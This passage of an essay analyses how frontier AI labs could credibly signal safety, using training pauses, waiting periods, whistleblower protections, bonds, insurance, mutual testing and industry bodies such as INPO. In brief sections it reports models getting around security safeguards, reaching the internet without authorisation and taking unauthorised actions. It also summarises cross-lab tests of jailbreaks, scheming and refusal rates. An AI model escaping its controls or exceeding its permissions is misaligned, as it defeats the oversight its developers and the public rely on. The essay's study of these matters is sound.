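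If the delay costs both labs 60, both will delay and rivals will learn nothing. The sacrifice is as large as before, but a careless lab is now just as willing to make it. Deliberately wasting money would likewise prove mainly that a lab had money.

A signal can also stop working when trust becomes more valuable. If a stock market listing or a favorable law raised the value of trust to 200, the careless lab would gain 50 by delaying, so it would copy the careful lab.

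In practice, rivals don't know these costs exactly. If trust is worth 100 and careless labs' costs are spread evenly between 50 and 150, half of those labs will delay. A rival that was 50% confident that a lab was careful should be 67% confident after seeing it delay, which is just enough to make care the rival's best reply in the first version of the two-lab game.

A delay is also weaker evidence of care if the lab can reverse it. If the careless lab thinks it has a 70% chance of quietly abandoning the delay before incurring any cost, its expected cost falls from 150 to 45, which is less than the careful lab's cost. Faking the delay would cost even less, if outsiders couldn't tell. If a delay also benefits a lab commercially, even one with no interest in safety may choose to delay.

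### Four ways to pay

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this thinking to AI. It describes four kinds of costly signal that the political scientist Kai Quek set out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) for relations between states. Quek sorts them by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next.

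| Mechanism | When a lab pays | CSET's example from AI | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Publicly committing to test its models | Nobody may notice the breach |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Building a large testing facility | A rich, careless lab can afford one too |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Verifying AI systems continuously, or accounting for how data centres use their chips | The lab can stop paying |
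| Reducible costs | At once, but it can earn the money back | Investing in models that are easier to interpret | The investment may pay off for commercial reasons |

One action can combine several of these. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Installments are less certain because the sender may stop paying, so Quek suggests the sender may also have to tie its hands. A lab that promises five years of outside monitoring could also stop paying, so a contract with a penalty for cancelling would make its promise more believable.

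Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. Small sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal no more credible than a free one, but large ones made it more credible. Reducible costs helped even when small. These results show what persuades observers, which may differ from what should persuade them. Still, a cost that the sender recovers only by keeping its promise is appealing, because a careful lab expects to recover it and a careless lab does not.

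### The Claude that stayed on the shelf

A CSET case study compares Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, because it feared speeding up the AI race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a long document that described the model's dangers and what the company had done about them.

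CSET treated both the system card and Anthropic's restraint as costly signals, and thought Anthropic's restraint was more effective. ChatGPT's launch had already set off a rush among competitors, which CSET thought overshadowed the system card. Anthropic had shown restraint by accepting the loss of future revenue, which CSET classed as an installment cost.

Anthropic probably lost a great deal by not releasing Claude in the summer of 2022. ChatGPT later reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, and Anthropic might have had some of them. But a signal's value depends on what the sender expected to lose, and few people that summer expected a chatbot to become so popular. Rivals also couldn't confirm why Anthropic hadn't released Claude. A young company might have lacked the chips or staff to serve the public, and Anthropic fully explained its decision only later.

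Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report, was on OpenAI's board. *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (The New York Times, 2023) reports that Altman complained to her that the report criticised OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's, and told colleagues that it was damaging while US regulators were investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic work. Senior figures at OpenAI discussed whether to remove her. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and Toner left the board after he returned. A company that let a director publish criticism of it would be accepting a small harm that a more secretive company would avoid. Altman's reaction therefore harmed OpenAI's reputation for openness more than a few paragraphs about a system card could have.

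### Careful labs pay too

A careful lab would prefer a signal that does it no harm, but such a signal may be hard to find. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains why finding one is harder for peaceful countries than for belligerent ones. A country that is willing to fight over a territory loses little by taking steps that commit it to fighting. A country that wants to show peaceful intentions usually has to make itself more vulnerable, for instance by giving up weapons, and it suffers if the other side turns out to be hostile. A signal is credible because sending it would hurt a dishonest sender, but the most prominent signals of peaceful intent hurt honest senders too.

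A lab that slows down also takes a risk, because its rivals could use the time to overtake it. If they would, a careful lab might lose 110 by delaying instead of 60. It would then refuse to delay, even though a careless lab would lose still more. So rivals shouldn't conclude that a lab is careless just because it won't slow down when its rivals don't.

Yoder adds that it is often hard to tell which of a sender's interests explains a friendly act. For example, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that in September 2026 Altman had discussed a voluntary safety pause with OpenAI staff while the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause in training would free chips for paying customers. OpenAI may well have been worried about safety, but the shortage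 meant that it would give up less by pausing, as would a careless company in the same position.

Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed it had stopped training and evaluating its strongest models in September to work on safety, and that this set it back against competitors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman had warned the shift towards safety would be costly. But any lab can claim to have made such a sacrifice, so a rival would want evidence that the chips were idle.

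### Pausing after an accident, and without one

OpenAI's September pause came after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training for several weeks after its models' break-ins came to light. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

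The exit criteria help because they make it harder to end the work on a convenient date. But almost any company would stop to fix a hole that had just embarrassed it. Suppose 95% of careful labs and 80% of careless ones would pause after such an accident. A pause should then raise a rival's confidence that the lab is careful only from 50% to 54%. If 30% of careful labs and 10% of careless ones would pause without an accident, an unprompted pause should raise that confidence from 50% to 75%. The unprompted pause is therefore the better signal, even though most careful labs would not make one.

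Amodei's announcement of 30 November is more interesting than the earlier pauses. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Yicai reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional people to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

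Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it was risking about half of it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. They thought this estimate was slightly too low. The two estimates measure different things, and a rival judging Anthropic's sacrifice would care about sales as well as research. But if Anthropic loses only a few days of research, a careless lab could have accepted the same delay fairly easily.

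Anthropic might have given up nothing by delaying. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers out of capabilities work, which is harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle. A third expected someone to blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead.

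Rivals could not settle the argument from outside, but METR's embedded evaluators might. They could check the job logs, where a large pretraining run would stand out. They could also look for planning documents from before the decision, to see whether Anthropic had ever intended to start a run in November. The planning documents matter more, because a lab that never planned a run for that month could truthfully report that none took place.

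Anthropic can resume training in January, but it will still have lost six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. An extension would be a stronger signal than the original announcement because it would show that the company had a standard and stuck to it even when it wanted to start.

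The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, possibly for unrelated reasons. But any lab that expected investors to like a delay would have a motive to announce one.

### Fourteen days

In the same essay, Amodei said that Anthropic would try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research that makes future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one.

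*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for earlier milestones are similar, with a delay of about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic could therefore lose much more research time to the wait than to the six-week delay, but only if it kept the wait in place through many generations of models. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment and can end it at any time.

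Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. He calculated that it would add up to less than three months of delay over six generations of Claude, and he objected that Amodei would not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors would do the same. The strength of this moral criticism depends on how dangerous one thinks the race is, but the gap between the two waits also gives rivals an idea of how long Anthropic will delay when its competitors have not agreed to.

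A lab can easily make a waiting period checkable. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a lab send an auditor a hash of each new model version and use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The hash fixes the start date and identifies the model. The auditor would still need the lab's job logs to confirm that nobody used the model early, and somebody would have to decide which models count as advancing the frontier. If Anthropic makes that decision itself, it can avoid the wait by calling a new model a minor update.

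OpenAI replied that day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman called for agreed limits. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this proposal and OpenAI's earlier pause, but no new delay or waiting period to match Anthropic's. Altman had been quicker to follow in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

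Amodei's theory is that such steps spread through recruiting. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to become more interested in it. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) is only partly persuaded, arguing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act. The recruiting advantage also offsets part of the cost of responsible practices, which makes them more likely to spread but weakens them as signals. They remain informative if recruits would find out that a practice was fake and leave.

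### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was too good at hacking. It gave access to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Outsiders could confirm this restriction more easily than any training delay, since anyone could see that they couldn't buy the model. They could also check part of Anthropic's stated reason. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though it was less sure of the practical gain in finding them.

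Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos with safeguards that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It had filed confidentially for its stock market listing eight days earlier.

The timing is consistent with a sincere restriction, because a careful lab would also build safeguards and then release the model. But a careless lab would have had reasons to hold Mythos back too. If customers had used it to break into banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and perhaps new laws. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, and the selected organisations were potential customers. The restriction is better evidence that Anthropic took hacking seriously than that it would hold back a model whose dangers were less obvious to others.

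| Action | What it cost | Could outsiders confirm it? | Could the lab undo it? | Commercial benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holding back Claude, 2022 | Probably a large early share of the chatbot market | Only that Claude was not on sale, not why | No | Little at the time |
| Restricting Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About two months of general sales | Yes | Yes, and it sold a guarded version from June | Publicity and ties with large customers |
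| Six-week training delay, November 2026 | Up to six weeks of its lead, or very little if it had no run ready | Only with access to logs and plans | Not once the time has passed | Possibly goodwill from new investors |
| 14-day wait, November 2026 | A few weeks of research progress, if it lasts | Only with access to logs | At any time | Influence over a rule that would also bind rivals |

The blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* judges the company's record more harshly. It focuses on Anthropic's offer in June to pause if competitors verifiably did the same. Such an offer becomes a costly signal only if competitors accept it. Until then it requires no sacrifice, so a careless lab could make it too.

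### Letting staff talk

Freeing employees to criticise their company is one of the few signals that would do little harm to a careful lab but a lot to a careless one. Suppose 100 people at a careless lab know that it skipped a promised test. If contracts and fear discourage them from talking, and each has a 0.1% chance of speaking out, the public has about a 10% chance of finding out. If they are free to talk and each has a 2% chance of doing so, that chance rises to 87%. If exposure would do the lab 200 units of harm, freeing its staff would add about 154 units of harm on average, more than the 100 units it could gain in trust. A careful lab might lose 10 units to leaks and unfair complaints.

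OpenAI's old exit agreements show how a lab can suppress evidence from former employees. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the agreements banned departing employees from criticising the company for life, and that those who refused to sign could lose their shares. Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said that the shares he expected to forfeit made up about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal was itself a costly signal, because someone who only wanted attention would have been unlikely to accept such a loss for the freedom to speak.

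Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their shares, and released most of them from the promise. Almost any company would have retreated after that much bad publicity, so the decision was weak evidence of good intentions. Its lasting effect is more useful, because rivals can now infer more from what former staff say or don't say.

Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. That July, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. He said people who had signed them were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns.

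*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024 by current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asks companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. An anonymous channel that ends at the board protects staff, but rivals learn nothing from it. A careless lab would be more worried by a channel that also reaches an outside body.

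California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Obeying the law doesn't set a lab apart, because careless labs have to obey it too. To stand out, a lab would have to go further, perhaps by protecting all its staff and contractors, or by letting departing employees show their exit agreements to an auditor. The law does make other signals more believable, since a lab that faked a training pause would risk being reported by its own engineers.

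Employees who own shares may still keep quiet when their contracts no longer require it. An employee with most of their savings in a newly listed company has a strong reason not to hurt its share price. Rivals should therefore give more weight to criticism from people who still own stock, and less to their praise.

### Boards, bonds and insurance

A lab can also give someone else the power to stop it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees are not supposed to profit from the company's success. A careless lab should be more reluctant than a careful one to accept such an arrangement, because it is more likely to do something that an independent board would block.

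Giving a board power over a lab is a credible signal only if the board can prevail when staff and investors oppose it. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The dispute was not publicly about any particular release, but it showed rivals that staff and investors could overrule the formal structure. A careless lab that expects to win such a dispute loses little by setting up a board that looks powerful. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic's trust has never blocked a release, so nobody can say whether it would prevail.

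A financial bond would rely less on anyone's courage. The lab would deposit money with a third party and lose it if an auditor found that the lab had broken a specific promise. This is a reducible cost of the kind Quek describes. Suppose being trusted is worth 100 to a lab, and the auditor catches half of careless labs and wrongly condemns 2% of careful ones. A bond of 250 would cost a careless lab 125 on average, which is more than the trust is worth, and a careful lab only 5 plus lost interest. If the auditor catches just one careless lab in ten, the bond has to be more than 1,000. A large bond can therefore make up for a weak audit, but it also means a careful lab loses more if it is wrongly condemned.

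American coal companies have to post bonds of this kind before they dig, so that there is money to restore the land. Some states let large companies "self-bond", which meant little more than promising to pay, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A lab's bond would likewise need to be in cash or guaranteed by someone else, and large enough to matter to a company that can raise $81 billion. No frontier lab appears to have posted one. The bond would also need to be tied to a promise more precise than OpenAI's 20% pledge, to avoid years of legal dispute over whether the lab had broken it.

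The price of a lab's liability insurance could signal how careful the lab is. An insurer that inspected several labs and charged one of them half as much for the same cover would be backing its opinion with its own money, which neither METR nor an ordinary auditor does. But insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and few such records exist for frontier AI. Insurers also cap what they will pay, so one that covers only the first few hundred million dollars of damage has a reason to care about data leaks and chatbot lawsuits, but much less reason to care whether an accident costs a billion dollars or a trillion.

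Liability has the same limit, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Below that limit, a careless lab should expect to pay more in damages than a careful one. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei opposes weakening existing liability and says that obeying AI legislation should not shield companies from it. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. Amodei's position would be better evidence of Anthropic's care if the company put it in a contract, for instance by agreeing in advance to pay for certain kinds of damage without making victims prove negligence, because a lab that expected to cause such damage would be reluctant to sign.

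## Can rivals check one another directly?

An insurer may know too little about frontier AI to judge how careful a lab is, but competing labs employ many of the people who know most about it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of mutual inspection. Each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published the results.

### The 2025 exchange

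OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, the connection that paying developers use. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, and both matched o3's perfect score on a test of protecting a password. They were generally easier to jailbreak (trick into breaking their rules) than o3 and o4-mini. On questions that can lead a model to make things up, they refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and gave more wrong answers. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found general chat models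 such as GPT-4.1 susceptible to misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic's tests had found room for improvement in its own models.

Praise from a competitor can be unusually good evidence. Suppose a hostile rival looks hard for faults, so it passes only 60% of careful labs and 5% of careless ones. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a lab is careful should be 92% confident after a pass. A failure should lower that confidence only to 30%, since the rival had a motive to find fault. But two labs that test each other can also tacitly agree to go easy. If they pass 95% of careful labs and 80% of careless ones, a pass should raise the observer's confidence only to 54%. OpenAI and Anthropic published each other's faults, which suggests they had no such understanding.

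The tests were still a poor guide to which company was more careful. In one set, OpenAI reused conversations that its testers had designed to break particular models, so a model with different weaknesses could do well by luck. OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions. It had also launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so they covered models that GPT-5 had already begun to replace in ChatGPT.

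More importantly, an API shows only how a model behaves. Neither company could learn from it whether the other had run the tests it promised, who had approved a release over whose objections, or what unreleased models the other had. The companies presumably liked using the public API because it revealed little that a paying customer couldn't find out.

Both labs had reason to be cautious about going further. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools the same month, after OpenAI programmers allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models. A competitor with access to training records could copy much more.

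Mutual testing was evidently not routine a year later. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Musk said in September 2026 that the largest American developers and a few of China's best should let competitors test their models before release. That would catch problems earlier than the 2025 exchange could, but it would also tell every competitor what a lab was about to launch, and it would still examine models instead of the companies that make them.

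### Reactor operators as hostages

American nuclear companies have let their peers inspect them much more closely. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Teams that include staff on loan from other plants spend about two weeks at each site, roughly every two years. They watch operators work, interview managers and read maintenance records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

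INPO shares the ratings with other operators but not with the public. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives the latest rating of every plant, by name. Executives whose plants had done badly were embarrassed in front of their peers. The industry's insurer also used the ratings to set premiums, so plants with bad ratings paid more.

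This is close to what a frontier lab would want, since operators can convince competitors without publishing anything. Rees's title explains why the operators agreed to it. They believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company's future depended on its least careful peer. Federal law reinforces this dependence by making all reactor operators contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

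Shame did not always work quickly. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but it needed the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to stop the reactors. The NRC shut the plant down in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988, INPO's president wrote to the owner that its approach had not really changed, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

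Rees credited much of INPO's success to the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He also pointed out that INPO had few members and that regulation limited competition between them. Most sold electricity in their own territories, so a utility in Ohio could send its best engineers to help one in Georgia without losing customers. If OpenAI did the same for another AI lab, it would be helping a company that competes for its customers.

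His evidence lacks a comparison group because every operator joined INPO. Plants became safer, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement INPO caused.

### A velvet glove in the chemical industry

The chemical industry is a better test, because many companies stayed out of its programme. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices.

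The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but outsiders did not have to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist, and it had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

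King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), examined whether Responsible Care worked. They used the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

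Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. In a stricter analysis that removed fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped its members improve.

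The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, while members could point to their membership instead of their emissions.

These results may partly reflect better record-keeping. If members reported their emissions more fully, they would have looked dirtier than they were. The study also covers only pollution, and Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents.

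Careless companies have the most to gain from joining such a scheme, so membership can be evidence that a lab is careless. Suppose 60% of careless labs and 50% of careful ones join a safety club that checks nothing. A rival that was 50% confident that a lab was careful should be only about 45% confident after the lab joins.

Responsible Care later became stricter. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists features that successful programmes tend to share, including impartial checks and pressure from campaigners or a government that might step in.

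| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Body planned by AI labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | The company itself | Outside testers and accredited auditors |
| Who sees the result | All the industry's chief executives, but not the public | The trade association | Undecided |
| What happens to a careless member | Embarrassment, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | An offer of help | Undecided |
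| Outside authority | A regulator that can close the plant | None behind the codes | None in the current plan |
| Competition between members | Weak | Strong | Very strong |

### A stockbrokers' watchdog for AI

Hassabis proposed a shared body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that labs would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test those. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) adds that the labs would pay for it, but its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source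 community.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, because he wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release. Altman instead took the International Atomic Energy Agency as his model.

FINRA can be strict because the government backs it. The law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join, and FINRA can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. FINRA is therefore more like INPO, which has the NRC's backing, than like Responsible Care.

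The version the labs are now planning no longer has this feature. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already in talks before Amodei's September essay, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The three labs had wanted federal oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that a draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, and that the White House told the labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

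*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs now hope to launch the authority by early 2027, without government oversight. Nobody has said what the authority could do to a lab that broke its rules.

The body's planned duties match what a rival would want to know. 李 reports that it would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, and accredit auditors. It would also specify how labs should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments, which would make it much easier to tell when a lab had broken one. The working group has not decided whether the body should run tests itself, since a centre in the Commerce Department already tests some models.

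The authority would also leave out some important competitors. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to face the first assessments, according to 李, and some people fear that the leading labs will write standards that keep smaller rivals out. If one careless lab can undo the benefit of the others' restraint, a group of three labs can't give its members all the assurance they need.

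Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already have a group with a similar purpose, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded in 2023 to work on safety and common standards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that members have used it to share information about Chinese competitors that train models on the output of American ones. This shows that the labs can exchange sensitive information when they face a common threat. But reporting someone else's misconduct is much easier than reporting one's own, and the Forum has no INPO-style inspections.

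A shared insurance fund might give the labs more reason to inspect each other. Suppose six labs agree to split the cost of any accident equally, and one lab's carelessness adds $60 million a year to the expected cost. The other five would pay $50 million of that, so they would want inspectors inside the careless lab. Without inspections, the fund would weaken each lab's reason to be careful, because the careless lab would pay only $10 million of the cost it added.

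### What competitors may tell each other

Even labs willing to check one another have to worry about antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The risk depends on what the labs exchange and whether they agree to act on it.

| What the labs exchange or agree | Antitrust risk | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
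| Safety results for models already on sale | Low | Customers could run many of the same tests |
| Security flaws and accident reports | Low | They help everyone fix problems and reveal little about prices or plans |
| Common safety standards | Moderate | The leaders could write them to exclude smaller rivals |
| Launch dates and abilities of unreleased models | High | Each lab could relax if it knew that no rival was about to overtake it |
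| A joint limit on speed, computing power or releases | Highest | It directly restricts what customers can buy |

A safety motive does not fully protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is dangerous. A pact between labs to slow down would rest on much the same argument as the engineers' ban.

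Competitors can also misuse cooperation. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay adopting them, since no company had to fear that a rival would adopt one first. The companies settled without admitting guilt. A joint safety body could likewise give its members an excuse to do no more than the slowest of them.

The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will have to show that the companies actually made an agreement. Companies that independently make the same choice have not conspired, even if each is watching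 the others, and an executive can endorse an essay without promising anything to anyone.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. They may both be right about different activities. A lab can open its files to an auditor, publish its test results and delay its own model without anyone's permission. That might be enough if each lab would keep to its safety standards once it was confident that its rivals were doing the same. But if a lab could still gain by cheating, the labs would need a binding agreement with penalties, which is the kind most likely to break antitrust law.

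Instead of granting a waiver, regulators could issue guidance on what the labs may share. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2014, when they stated that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. But private plaintiffs can sue under the same statute, so the chatbot subscribers could still take the labs to court even if regulators promised not to prosecute.

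King and Lenox cite antitrust rules as one reason the chemical association had so little power to punish its members. The same rules could weaken the planned AI authority, since a private body that kept a competitor's model off the market would risk a lawsuit. FINRA has more legal protection because Congress authorised the arrangement and the SEC supervises it. Federal oversight would therefore give the AI authority a credible penalty and more legal protection when imposing it.

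### Putting someone in the middle

A neutral intermediary can reduce the legal risk and protect trade secrets at the same time. It might work like this:

1. Each lab writes its own safety promises, without consulting the others.
2. It gives the intermediary its test logs, release decisions and a list of its models, under a contract that forbids disclosure.
3. The intermediary checks the records against the promises, with some of the access that METR has at Anthropic.
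4. It tells all the labs which promises each one kept, after the release in question, and nothing about future products.

The labs would never see each other's files or have to agree on how fast to go. A small group of chief executives would still see a candid verdict, as chief executives do at INPO.

Even a summary published by the intermediary can reveal a single lab's figure. Suppose three labs report what share of their computing power goes to safety, and the intermediary publishes the average, 8%. A lab whose own share is 6% can work out that the other two shares add up to 18%. If one of those two labs has already published its figure of 12%, the third lab's share must be 6%. With so few labs, it would be safer to report only whether each lab met its own target.

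Using an intermediary also wouldn't make an illegal agreement legal. If labs used one to promise each other that they would slow down as long as the others did, a court could treat the messages as if the labs had exchanged them directly. Someone would also have to choose and pay the intermediary without giving any lab power over its conclusions, which is a problem auditors face too.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other measures, such as a duty to fix the problems they find. An intermediary that only reports to competitors has the same limit, but its findings would still help a lab decide whether to keep up its own precautions.

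### Labs in rival countries

No American body could easily inspect a Chinese lab, and Chinese companies have little reason to trust one that tried. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that during the G7 summit in June, Amodei suggested areas of international cooperation that would exclude China. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that China wants a global organisation open to every country. It also questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval.

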